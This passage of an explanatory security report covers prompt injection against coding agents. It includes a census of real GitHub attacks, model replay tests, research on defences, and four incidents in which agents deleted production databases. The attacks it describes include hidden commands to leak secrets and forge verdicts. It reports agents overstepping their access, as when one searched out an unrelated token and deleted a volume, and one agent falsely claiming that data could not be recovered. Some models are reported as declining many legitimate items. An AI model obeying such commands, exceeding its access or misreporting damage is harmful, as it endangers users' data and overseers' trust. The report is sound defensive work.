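Nineteen of the 43 attacks tried to steal secrets. One, in OpenAI's Codex repository, was disguised as an update to the issue-labeling agent's instructions and told the agent to contact an outside server and print its environment variables.

Sixteen attacks tried to get someone else's agent to do an extra task for the attacker. Eleven of these came from one account, which posted bait issues in its own repositories on a single day. Any agent that took on one of the issues was supposed to star all of the account's projects, follow the account and copy the repository before fixing anything. Another attacker requested a new command for a small Discord game and hid instructions in the request for the agent to award the requester a million points each time anyone used the command, and to keep this secret during review.

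The remaining eight tried to make an agent return a verdict the attacker chose. In a Microsoft repository, an attacker used a fake internal note to claim that the issue had already passed review and to order the sorting agent to output the values that would let it through. The attacker needs no shell access or credentials if the pipeline acts on the agent's answer without checking it.

None of the 43 attacks aimed to delete files or databases. This is unsurprising in build pipelines, where the machines are temporary, and it is weak evidence about attacks on agents that run on developers' own machines. The best-known destructive instructions were in a Java library's output and in Amazon's editor extension, and the census covered neither kind of place.

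Many of the attackers had studied their targets. Twenty-four attacks addressed a specific agent that the project runs, and 17 of those agents sorted issues. Nine attacks, including the token theft attempted on Gemini CLI in July, named the agent's tools or output fields. The attackers' accounts did not look disposable, since the median account among those that still existed had been open for 2.8 years when it posted the attack.

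Some of these people were probably security researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that record incoming requests, which researchers often use to prove that a command has run. Nakibly and Babo left out 11 harmless tests that were openly labeled as tests, but counted these six because such a service can receive real secrets. The number of attempts with criminal intent could therefore be well below 43.

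Attacks do not yet appear to be increasing. The complete part of the data contains 15 attacks in June, five in July, eight in August and four in September, and the bait issues make up most of June's total. Over the same months, hidden text aimed at AI rose overall from 7.0 to 15.4 findings per million new issues and pull requests, mainly because projects were leaving notes for their own agents.

Attackers might be able to exploit that habit. Forty-seven of the notes recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check, and anyone who can comment on a public project can type the same thing. Nakibly and Babo did not test whether the agents or programs that read these notes check who wrote them, so it is unclear whether a forged note would work. None of the attacks they found imitated a note that a project uses.

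Maintainers seldom remove these attacks. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Seven of the eight deleted ones were the bait account's own issues, and only one of the targeted projects had removed an attack. Closing an issue does not help, because an agent that opens it later still receives the hidden text.

Attackers on GitHub evidently have little need for hiding places more sophisticated than HTML comments. All 2,281 cases were in HTML comments, but that search covered nothing else. The READMEs are better evidence because the search there also covered invisible Unicode characters, white text and styling that hides part of a page. HTML comments still accounted for 105 of the 107 projects. Invisible characters appeared in 1,777 READMEs, nearly always for innocent reasons. Only one README contained invisible text addressed to an agent,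 a request to praise a particular contributor's work. However, the search did not cover instruction files, where Pillar Security hid its invisible text.

### Replaying the attacks

The census shows what people posted, but not whether any agent obeyed. To get some idea of whether agents would, Nakibly and Babo tried all 43 attacks on five models, each set up as the kind of agent the attacker had in mind. Dummy tools recorded what each model tried to do. An attack counted as successful only if the model took the attacker's action when the hidden text was present but not when it was absent.

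Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra obeyed none of the attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, obeyed eight (19%), one of them only in part. These were four of the eight attacks meant to forge a verdict and four of the 19 meant to steal data. In the Codex issue, it tried to contact the attacker's server and print the environment variables.

Luna's result may matter more in practice than the four clean ones. A project that runs an agent on every new issue has good reason to choose a cheap, fast model, and seven of Luna's eight failures came in attacks on agents that sort issues.

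Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet had clean results, but Opus gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items and Sonnet gave none to 16. Not answering stops the attack but leaves the issue unsorted, so a stranger could still disrupt the agent's work. GPT-5.6 Terra had clean results without refusing any items.

Each model had only one try at each item, and an attack that needed several steps was judged only on the first. Zero successes in 43 tries is compatible with a true success rate of several percent, and many models in the Gray Swan competition had rates in that range after thousands of attempts. The attacks were also fixed texts, and some attackers would presumably have revised theirs after seeing them fail. However, a real project may have safeguards that the replay left out.

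### What the census could not see

A search for hidden text misses every attack written in visible text. It would not have found the issue title that Khan wrote to hijack Cline's agent, the pull request title that Guan used against Claude's security reviewer, or Noma's polite request from a supposed sales executive. Attackers have little reason to hide their instructions if they know that no person will read an issue before the agent does.

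The search also left out program code, commit messages, instruction files, images and the output of dependencies, and it could not cover private repositories or developers' laptops. Forever Security reported a real attack on a coding agent that no survey of GitHub issues could have found, because the AGENTS.md file used in it was in a customer's Downloads folder.

Nakibly and Babo searched some kinds of text less thoroughly than others. They found no attacks in comments, but they took comments only from the public archive, which in August 2026 held roughly 2% of the issue volume in their own collection. The sorting models may also have discarded some attacks before a person could see them. They therefore treat their counts as lower bounds for GitHub.

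Attempts on GitHub are rare today, but attacks can be cheap to produce. Li and colleagues generated successful attacks on OpenClaw for less than ten cents each. The number of attempts could therefore grow quickly if more people decided that hijacking an agent was worth the trouble. A team that relaxes its agents' permissions because attacks are rare would be assuming that they will stay rare.

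## Defences that rely on the model, the text or a person's approval

The least disruptive defences against hidden commands leave the agent's access unchanged. They train the model to ignore planted instructions, filter the text it reads, or have a person approve its actions in advance.

### Training the model to rank its instructions

The labels on the messages in an agent's prompt only help if the model pays attention to them. OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a rule for which message wins when two conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule formally. The order of priority is system, developer, user, tool. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be all possible responses, and let $\mathcal{C}_i$ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role. The model works down the list:

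$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if this leaves at least one response,} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request.

The rule leaves two openings for an attacker. Under it, the model discards an instruction only if it conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and many attacks on coding agents involve no such conflict. For example, a user who asks an agent to run the tests has not forbidden it to install a package that an error message recommends. The ranking also depends on the harness labeling text correctly. Cline's workflow copied the titles of issues written by strangers into Claude's prompt, where Claude could mistake them for part of the project's own request.

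The training teaches more suspicion than the formula requires, since Guo and colleagues treat all tool output as untrusted. They wrote simple tasks, such as replying in a certain format or keeping a password secret, each with a short program to check the response. During training, a second model acted as the attacker, writing a conflicting message, testing it and revising it for a limited number of tries. The model being trained earned a reward for following the higher-priority instruction. Some tasks were harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing those counted as a failure, so the model could not succeed by refusing everything.

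The team trained GPT-5-Mini this way. The share of injections it resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal set of injections against agents. On a public test, it rose only from 88% to 91%. The model also became slightly worse at ordinary chat. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack it and revise their attempts, with a bounty that was usually $510. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. When another copy of the model also checked each response, they succeeded on 7.1%.

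Those tasks involved goals such as protecting a PIN, so the percentages don't measure the risk to a code repository. They do show that the training made attacks considerably harder, though not impossible, for people who could adapt their methods. When the researchers trained another model to attack the finished one, the attacking model's success rate kept rising as its training went on.

### Attackers who adapt to the defense

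The 100% score came from a fixed set of attacks, and such a score can mean little against an attacker who adapts to the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden answers), most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defense, they repeatedly generated attack texts, scored them against the defended model, and revised the best ones. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

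One of the defenses, MetaSecAlign, trains a model on examples of injections so that it learns to ignore them. Fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, and the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Another, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to remind the model of its task. The adaptive attack raised the success rate against it from as little as 1% to over 95%. One successful injection presented the harmful action as a required step before the user's task, so repeating the task did not prevent it.

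Unlike a stranger filing a bug report, these attackers had plenty of computing power and, against some detectors, could see the detector's confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, however much effort it took. However, they also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants, who had only limited feedback. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

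Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed collection of attacks fails for the same reason it failed in image recognition, and that attacks need to be optimized during training. Guo and colleagues did this by having their attacker revise its messages against the current version of the model. Their model did better against human attackers, which is some evidence for this approach.

Newer models resist these attacks much better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests with Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended thinking on, 7.03% of attempts succeeded against the older Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. The test is somewhat weak by the standard Nasr and colleagues set, because Shade had developed its attacks against earlier models and could not adapt them to Opus 5. But it had developed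 them on the same scenarios used in the test, which a real attacker could rarely do.

A low attack success rate in one test may not predict the rate in later tests. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had failed. In the July test, 7% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, a later model. Either the later model was easier to attack or the attackers had improved.

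Opus 5.5 followed in September, and Anthropic says it roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, also largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding.

Other companies' models vary more. On a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models, an attacker with 15 tries had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5, compared with 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic published this comparison and is not a neutral source. However, Luna was also the only one of five models to follow any of the real attacks that Nakibly and Babo replayed from GitHub. OpenAI has admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according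 to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### What a 0.5% success rate means after 200 attempts

As an illustration, at 0.5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.995^{200} \approx 0.63,$$

or about 63%. Independence is an assumption, and the Gray Swan competition already gave reason to doubt it.

If every attempt on Opus 5 in Anthropic's test had had the same independent 0.56% chance of success, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but it did so in 13. In an older test of Claude Opus 4.5, success also rose more slowly with repeated attempts than independence would predict. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent,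 the rates would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after 100.

The formula overstates the danger in these tests because the successful attacks were concentrated in some scenarios. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 27 of the 40 scenarios, while roughly 1.7% of attempts succeeded in the other 13. A team usually doesn't know which kind of scenario its own project resembles.

### Detectors and instruction files

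Another approach is to catch the injection before the model acts on it. A detector is a separate program, usually a small language model, that reads incoming text and flags anything that looks like an attack. Teams can add one without changing the agent.

Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors. Their attacks evaded three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful attacks resembled routine office instructions, such as a statement that company policy required deleting a tracking file whenever somebody rescheduled a meeting. A detector strict enough to flag that sentence would also flag a lot of ordinary correspondence. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

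Instruction files are an especially hard case, because their purpose is to tell an agent what to do. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on them. Language models sometimes name software packages that do not exist, an error researchers call package hallucination. In the attack the paper studies, the attacker chooses the made-up name, publishes a malicious package under it, and adds text to a shared instruction file telling agents to use that package in place of a popular one such as numpy. The researchers used harmless packages on a private server.

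They also wrote a program, PackHallu, that improves the planted text over 20 rounds. In each round, it tests the text on a simulated agent, has a language model explain why the text failed and propose a new strategy, and rewrites the text accordingly. It scores each text by counting mentions of the malicious package anywhere in the agent's work, including its reasoning, because the final code alone shows too little about near misses. On average, agents imported the malicious package in 79% of tasks where they would normally have used the real one.

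For the detector test, the team collected 100 ordinary instruction files from public repositories and made a poisoned copy of each.

| Detector | Poisoned files missed | Ordinary files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |

PromptArmor uses a general-purpose model, here GPT-5, to check whether a text contains an injection. Maloyan and Namiot list its error rates as below 1% in earlier tests, but in this test it flagged a third of the ordinary files because they were full of instructions. PIShield had the best balance between false alarms and missed attacks, but a team that used it to check 1,000 instruction files, one of them poisoned, would still get about 110 false alarms and have a one-in-five chance of missing the poisoned one.

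Ranking instructions by source does not help much here either, since an instruction file has the authority of the project's owner. Wang and colleagues examined 87 tasks in which Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a poisoned CLAUDE.md. In 16 it became suspicious and refused. In three it recognized the text as an attack but followed it anyway, apparently because it came from the project's instructions. Among models tested in the same harness, the more capable ones were more vulnerable, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to those models following instructions more faithfully. The attack was much less successful on changes that spanned several files of a large project. Agents imported the malicious package in 19% of those tasks, probably because they had far more other text to read.

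Detectors work better when added to a model that already resists most attacks. Anthropic runs detectors it calls probes on the results of tool calls, and these lowered the success rate of attacks against Opus 5 in the coding tests from 0.56% to 0.18%. The number of scenarios with at least one successful attack fell from 13 to four. An attacker then has to find a text that hijacks the model without triggering the probes.

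### Removing hidden text

A simpler filter deletes any text a person wouldn't see. It doesn't have to classify text as malicious, so attackers can't evade it by rewording their commands. Stripping HTML comments would have removed all 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo found in GitHub issues and pull requests.

A blanket filter would also have removed about 35 times as many notes that projects had left to coordinate their own agents. Without those notes, two agents might work on the same bug. The filter would also delete the comments that some projects use as a precaution to restrict outside agents.

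Projects could move these notes into visible text or labels, but this would clutter pages that people read. A less drastic filter would keep comments from accounts that can already write to the repository and strip everyone else's. The harness would have to check who wrote each item, and the agents would have to stop relying on notes from outside contributors. The filter would also deal with forged approval notes.

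A filter can safely delete tag characters, which ordinary text hardly ever contains, but not every invisible character. Filtering out tag characters or comments doesn't affect attacks in visible text, and attackers would presumably switch to those if agents stopped receiving comments.

### Adding security rules to the agent's instructions

A team that can't retrain a model can still give it instructions on what to watch for. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates writing these instructions. It uses a language model to extract warning signs, such as particular commands and file paths, from known attacks or records of an agent's past failures. It then condenses them into at most 10,000 characters, which the operator puts in the system prompt at the start of every session.

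The team tested six models on RedCode, a benchmark of harmful requests to coding agents. A single set of rules covering every kind of threat lowered the share of harmful requests the models carried out from 67.4% to 43.6%. Rules written for one known kind of threat lowered it to 14.5%, but an operator seldom knows in advance which threat to expect. Across 731 legitimate programming tasks, agents with rules drawn from known attacks refused only about 0.14% on safety grounds. The team did not measure whether the agents completed the other tasks as well as they did without the rules.

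These results are only weak evidence about prompt injection. In RedCode, the harmful request is the agent's task, and Wu and colleagues make no separate claim about instructions planted in project files. Refusing a harmful task and ignoring a planted instruction are different abilities. For example, Opus 5.5 matched or beat its predecessor at resisting injection but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison. In CIPR, where the harmful code was in the project's files, written security rules barely changed the attack success rate.

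Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who had read the rules and written around them, but even fixed disguises had some effect. When the researchers wrapped the same requests in an invented persona or scenario, agents with one version of the broad rules carried out 47.8% of them, up from 40.1%. Rules in the system prompt are easy to add and worth having, but the agent can follow them only if it recognizes the situation they describe.

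### Asking a person

An approval prompt can stop a risky action even if a hidden command has misled the model. This works only if the harness identifies the action as risky, the agent cannot turn the prompt off, and the person notices that something is wrong.

Deciding which actions are risky has proved difficult, and AWS added some safeguards only after somebody had demonstrated an attack. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) responds to reports by the security blog Embrace The Red. Amazon Q had been running find, grep and echo without asking, presumably because these commands look like ways of searching and displaying text. But find can also delete files or start other programs, and invisible characters could sometimes disguise the commands. AWS began requiring confirmation for them on 17 July 2025, and twelve days later for ping and dig, two network tools that could carry data out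 inside DNS lookups.

The agent must also be unable to approve its own actions. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let the agent edit the settings file controlling its approval prompts. An attacker could plant text presenting the edit as a recommended configuration, and once Copilot made the edit, it ran commands without asking. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by requiring the user to turn on automatic approval explicitly.

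Habituation, the tendency to respond less to a signal that keeps repeating and rarely matters, can weaken approval prompts. A developer who has to confirm 200 commands, one of them malicious, learns from the other 199 that clicking "yes" is safe. It is hard to say how quickly this happens with coding agents. The CIPR and PackHallu experiments both ran with approval prompts off, so they can't show how many attacks an attentive or a bored developer would have stopped.

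Even an attentive developer may lack the information to judge a command, as with the harmless-looking setup command in the 0DIN demonstration. A single approval can also cover far more than the user realizes. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in Amazon Q's editor plugins that let a project's configuration files run commands automatically once the user agreed to trust the project. A developer might reasonably have thought they were only agreeing to open and edit the files.

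Often nobody is watching the agent. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes a developer at the software company Clio who let the model work overnight across six repositories for more than 18 hours. If the agent had asked a question at midnight, nobody would have answered until morning.

### Asking a second model

Products increasingly use another model, rather than a person, to approve actions. Anthropic's auto mode combines the probes on incoming text with a classifier that blocks tool calls it flags as dangerous. The classifier can check every action in an overnight run, whereas a person may get bored and stop checking carefully. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic also introduced a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run.

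The best published results are for agents that use a web browser. Anthropic ran attacks by professional testers in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. With auto mode on, the rates were 0.08% and 0%. The Opus 4.8 result is more informative because that model was easy to hijack, yet auto mode stopped almost every attack.

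Anthropic's July system card gives coding results with the probes but not with the whole of auto mode, so it is unclear how much of this carries over to coding. A browser agent that suddenly sends private emails to a stranger is conspicuous, but coding agents routinely install packages and run setup scripts, so the classifier has to tell a malicious installation from hundreds of legitimate ones. The AI Now Institute got Claude Code and Codex to run its program in modes that relied on this kind of automated approval.

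Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat the probes and the classifier independently, since the probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions. Two checks make an attack harder, but they may not fail independently, because a script disguised as a well-known security tool could look harmless to both. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several detectors did not stop their adaptive attacks, although they did not test auto mode.

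### Who should bear the risk

Vendors and security researchers disagree about who is responsible when these defenses fail. One view is that a developer who runs an untrusted project accepts the risk, with or without an agent. OpenAI took a similar position when it told NVIDIA that a malicious dependency was already dangerous. Cursor and GitHub told Pillar Security that users were responsible for reviewing what the assistant suggests. In its 2025 bulletin, AWS refers customers to its "shared responsibility models", a cloud computing term for dividing security duties between the provider and the customer.

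Some of the researchers who found these flaws, including Guan, want agents to start with only the tools their task needs. A safer default protects people who never read security bulletins, and most developers can't work out which combination of settings lets a stranger's text reach a shell.

The vendors are right that no assistant can make a stranger's code safe to run. Their argument is weaker when the user had no reasonable way to see the danger, as with invisible text in an instruction file or a forged report from a monitoring service the company already uses. Vendors also decide what clicking "trust" permits. AWS seems to accept part of this criticism. Exploiting its 2026 flaw required the user to trust the project, but AWS still registered the flaw as a vulnerability and changed the product.

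Safer defaults also interrupt people, and people interrupted too often look for a way to turn the interruptions off. Kiro, AWS's AI code editor, has a Supervised mode and an Autopilot mode. Before August 2025, planted instructions could cause code to run without confirmation in either mode. AWS's fix added the confirmation only in Supervised mode.

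## Keeping the agent away from production

Training, filters and approval prompts are all meant to stop an agent from carrying out a hidden command, but some injections will still succeed. The damage from a successful injection is limited to what the agent can reach. A team should therefore separate development from production so that the agent cannot reach production.

The first premise has become weaker for the best models, and some teams that use them might never see an injection work. But no team can count on that, because even small chances can add up when an attacker keeps trying. A company that would not survive losing its database has reason to plan for an unlikely attack, while someone who could rebuild a hobby project in a weekend has much less reason to. The argument would still hold if prompt injection were eliminated, since agents also delete things by mistake.

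The second premise is nearly true by definition, because an agent can't delete a database that rejects its commands. The main exception is harmful code that the team later releases. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, likewise treats an agent's privileges as determining the risk it can introduce. It is much harder to know what an agent can reach. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice for programmers, points out that agents often have all of the developer's permissions. A credential in a forgotten file may also allow far more than its owner thinks.

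The conclusion follows from the premises only if the work can be done with the agent outside production and no easier measure, such as safer database tools, would give the same protection.

### Four deletions without an attacker

In each of the following cases, an agent working for its own user destroyed a live database by mistake. No hidden command was involved, so the cases show only how much an agent can destroy when it has access to production. An attacker who hijacked one of these agents could have used the same access to do harm deliberately.

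Replit lets people build and host an app by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software company founders, was building an app on Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was supposed to change, but the agent ignored it, fabricated data and deleted the production database. HackerNoon explains that Replit apps used a single database for both development and live customer data. The agent therefore did not have to cross any boundary to delete live data. SaaStr later wrote that nobody could have enforced a freeze within Replit's architecture, so the freeze was only an instruction that the model might ignore.

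The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that the deletion could not be rolled back. This was false, and Replit restored the data, but SaaStr says the claim nearly prevented the recovery. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* still describes the deletion as having happened without rollback. For anyone in Lemkin's position, it is safer to ask the hosting company than the agent whether the data is recoverable. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the failure "unacceptable", and within days the company began offering separate development and production databases.

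In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev lost the platform behind his DataTalks.Club courses while moving a different website to Amazon's cloud. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description and records what it created in a state file. Grigorev (2026) recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that Claude Code advised him to keep the new site's setup separate, but he put both sites in one setup to save perhaps $5–10 a month.

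The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing resources and began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old Terraform folder. Claude unpacked it, replacing the current state file with one that listed the whole course platform. Claude then decided that Terraform's destroy command would be a cleaner way to finish. This sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. It deleted the servers, the network and a database with two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic snapshots he had been counting on as backups.

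Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. The mistake could affect the courses only because the two projects shared a setup. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows.

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, had a separate staging environment. On 24 April 2026 its agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task there when it found a credential that didn't match. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created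 that token to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete production volumes. The agent used it to delete the volume with a single request, which took nine seconds.

The backups that PocketOS could see were stored in the same volume, so they disappeared too. The newest copy the company could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to pick up cars from businesses that no longer had their reservations. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

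Accounts differ on which credential the agent used. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an Amazon Web Services key and then tracked down the backups separately. Neither company's own statement supports this. In Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent used a Railway token stored on the user's machine, and says the token had access to the entire account, the broadest of the four kinds of access Railway offers.

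Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have avoided this. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted to one environment. Abdelwahab says a narrower kind of token could be, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, PocketOS had separated its environments but kept a credential for both in a file the agent could read.

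Railway later recovered PocketOS's data from copies that PocketOS hadn't known about and that its token couldn't delete. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps offsite disaster backups whether or not a customer has configured any, and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also reports the recovery.

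When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own earlier behavior is weak evidence of what caused that behavior. The deletion request is much better evidence that somebody or something had confused staging with production, because it went to a production volume in the middle of a staging task.

In the last case, in late July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and repair problems by itself. The agent was using Prisma, a tool for managing database structure. Older versions of Prisma work out what structure a database should have by replaying all its past changes in a disposable second database, called a shadow database, which they erase at the start of each run. The agent ran a command that compares two structures and gave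 the live database's address as the address of the shadow database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reports that Prisma deleted all 22 tables.

Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 saved comparisons, and its users and reviews. Prisma then began rebuilding the tables from an outdated set of changes that did not include two of them, so those two disappeared completely. Unlike Replit's agent, this one promptly told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was at fault. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 28 July. One report it collects says early August, which can't be right because Antipov's article appeared on 30 July.

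An approval prompt might not have helped the developer much, because "compare" sounds like a read-only command and the danger depended on which address followed which option.

These four cases became public because they were dramatic, so they aren't evidence of how often agents delete live data. They are more useful for showing how agents get access to production. Replit had only one database. Grigorev merged two projects to save a few dollars, PocketOS forgot about a token or misunderstood it, and the developer in July granted the access on purpose. Only that developer knew the agent could delete the live data.

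### Would safer tools be enough?

Crane blamed the companies that built the tools. Among other things, Crane wants hosting companies to require a confirmation that an agent can't supply by itself, and tokens limited to particular operations and environments. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) makes a similar argument on behalf of Prisma, whose tool erased the database in July. Database tools have long relied on users to know what they are doing, and Madden thinks agents just make the same mistakes faster than people do.

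Madden gives a good reason not to rely on warnings. When a tool refuses to run a destructive command without a person present, its error message often names the option that overrides the refusal, and an agent trying to complete the command will tend to add that option. In one case Madden cites, a request to change a database's structure ended with 87 dropped tables because a configuration file pointed at production and the tool didn't check for this.

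Prisma 8 therefore has no command for resetting a database, and no shadow database. It also records the version of each database's structure and does not apply a change planned for a different version. Under these rules, the July deletion could not have happened the way it did.

Railway also changed its product. Users who deleted a volume on its website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by a program, as in the PocketOS case, took effect immediately. Both kinds of deletion now have the 48-hour delay.

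Each of these protections covers only one way of destroying data. In a later post on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a business that had deleted the tables inside a database asked for the kind of rescue PocketOS had received. The reply was that the two cases were very different, since Railway keeps safeguards against the loss of a whole volume. In the July case, too, the tables disappeared from inside a database that was otherwise intact, so a delay on deleting volumes would not have brought them back.

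In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, another Railway customer, denseflux, describes asking an agent to install a new program beside a live application. The agent connected the program to the live database, and this overwrote the database. The customer's cheap plan did not include backups. Railway replied automatically that it doesn't restore data after actions like this, so PocketOS was lucky to have had a different kind of accident.

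Safer tools also help more against mistakes than against attacks. An agent about to delete something by accident will often stop when the tool refuses, at least if the error message doesn't offer a workaround. An attacker can put the workaround in the hidden command, or tell the agent to avoid the safe tool and connect to the database directly. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the database credentials from doing this, and says the real fix is to take the credentials away. This is a notable concession because Prisma sells the safer tool, although the company is also planning a service that would hold the credentials instead.

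### How to build the separation

The strongest boundary most small teams can easily get is a second cloud account, with development in one and production in the other. A cloud account holds a set of servers, databases and stored files, and a credential issued in one account doesn't work in another unless someone grants it access. Grigorev said after the deletion that he was considering separate accounts for his new site. Using folders, naming schemes or labels to separate development from production inside one account is weaker, because an administrator's key works on everything in it.

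Separate accounts achieve little if the production key stays on the laptop. The team has to search the files that the agent can read, including old scripts, saved logins and configuration files, and revoke any production credentials it finds there. Moving them to another folder is not enough, since the PocketOS agent searched for credentials. The team should also check what each remaining token can do, because its name or original purpose may be misleading. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns about keys that never expire or that several agents share, and about systems that check permission only at startup.

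Other teams can copy how Replit now handles credentials. The app's code always looks up the database's address under the same name, which holds the development address in the agent's sessions and the production address in the published app. The code doesn't have to be edited before a release, so nobody has a reason to give the agent the production address.

A user can still undo this separation by pasting a live database's address into the project's settings. On Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database address, so some users shared a database without meaning to. Replit shut those shared databases down in June 2026, almost a year after it introduced the separation.

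Network rules add a second barrier. If the production database accepts connections only from the production servers, a forgotten database password is useless on a developer's laptop. These rules don't block a forgotten key for managing the cloud account, because that key normally works over the public internet. Railway accepted the PocketOS deletion request from a developer's machine, and the agent never had to connect to the database.

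The test database should contain no real customers. A team can invent its test data or mask real records by replacing names, addresses and card numbers. Masked data keeps more of the odd cases that cause bugs, but what remains may still identify somebody. Even careful teams can end up with live data in the wrong place if an agent can fetch it. Smith reports an example from the head of AppViewX, which sells credential management. An agent that was supposed to create a sample database found a key to a remote server and copied real personal data from it to a place the whole team could see. The anecdote comes from a vendor and the team is unnamed, so it isn't strong evidence, but each step is plausible for an agent with that access.

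Changes then need another way to get into production. The agent proposes a change, a person reviews it, and the build pipeline, which holds the production credentials, installs it. Replit applies this process to the structure of the database as well as the code. When a user publishes, Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a temporary copy of production to test them on, and waits for approval before applying them. The reviewer has to pay attention, because Replit drops the data in a renamed column unless the user confirms that it is the same column.

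Developers also need to diagnose problems on the live site, and this need creates much of the pressure to give an agent production access. Replit's agent reads from a replica, a continuously updated copy that accepts no changes. An agent with that access can look up a failed order but can't delete it. If hijacked, though, it can still leak any customer records it can read. Error logs without personal details are usually a safer place to start.

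Two more measures limit the damage if the agent still gets a production credential. With deletion protection on, the cloud provider won't delete a database until somebody turns the setting off. Grigorev turned it on in both Terraform and Amazon, but notes that anyone with enough access can remove it with a command. A forced delay before deletion becomes permanent is harder to get around, provided that nobody can shorten it. Railway waits 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume, and Replit keeps a deleted production database for seven days.

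The other measure is to keep a backup that the agent can't delete because it never holds a credential that would let it. Grigorev's automatic snapshots and PocketOS's visible backups both didn't meet this requirement. A third cloud account used only for backups would meet it if the production system could add copies but not remove them.

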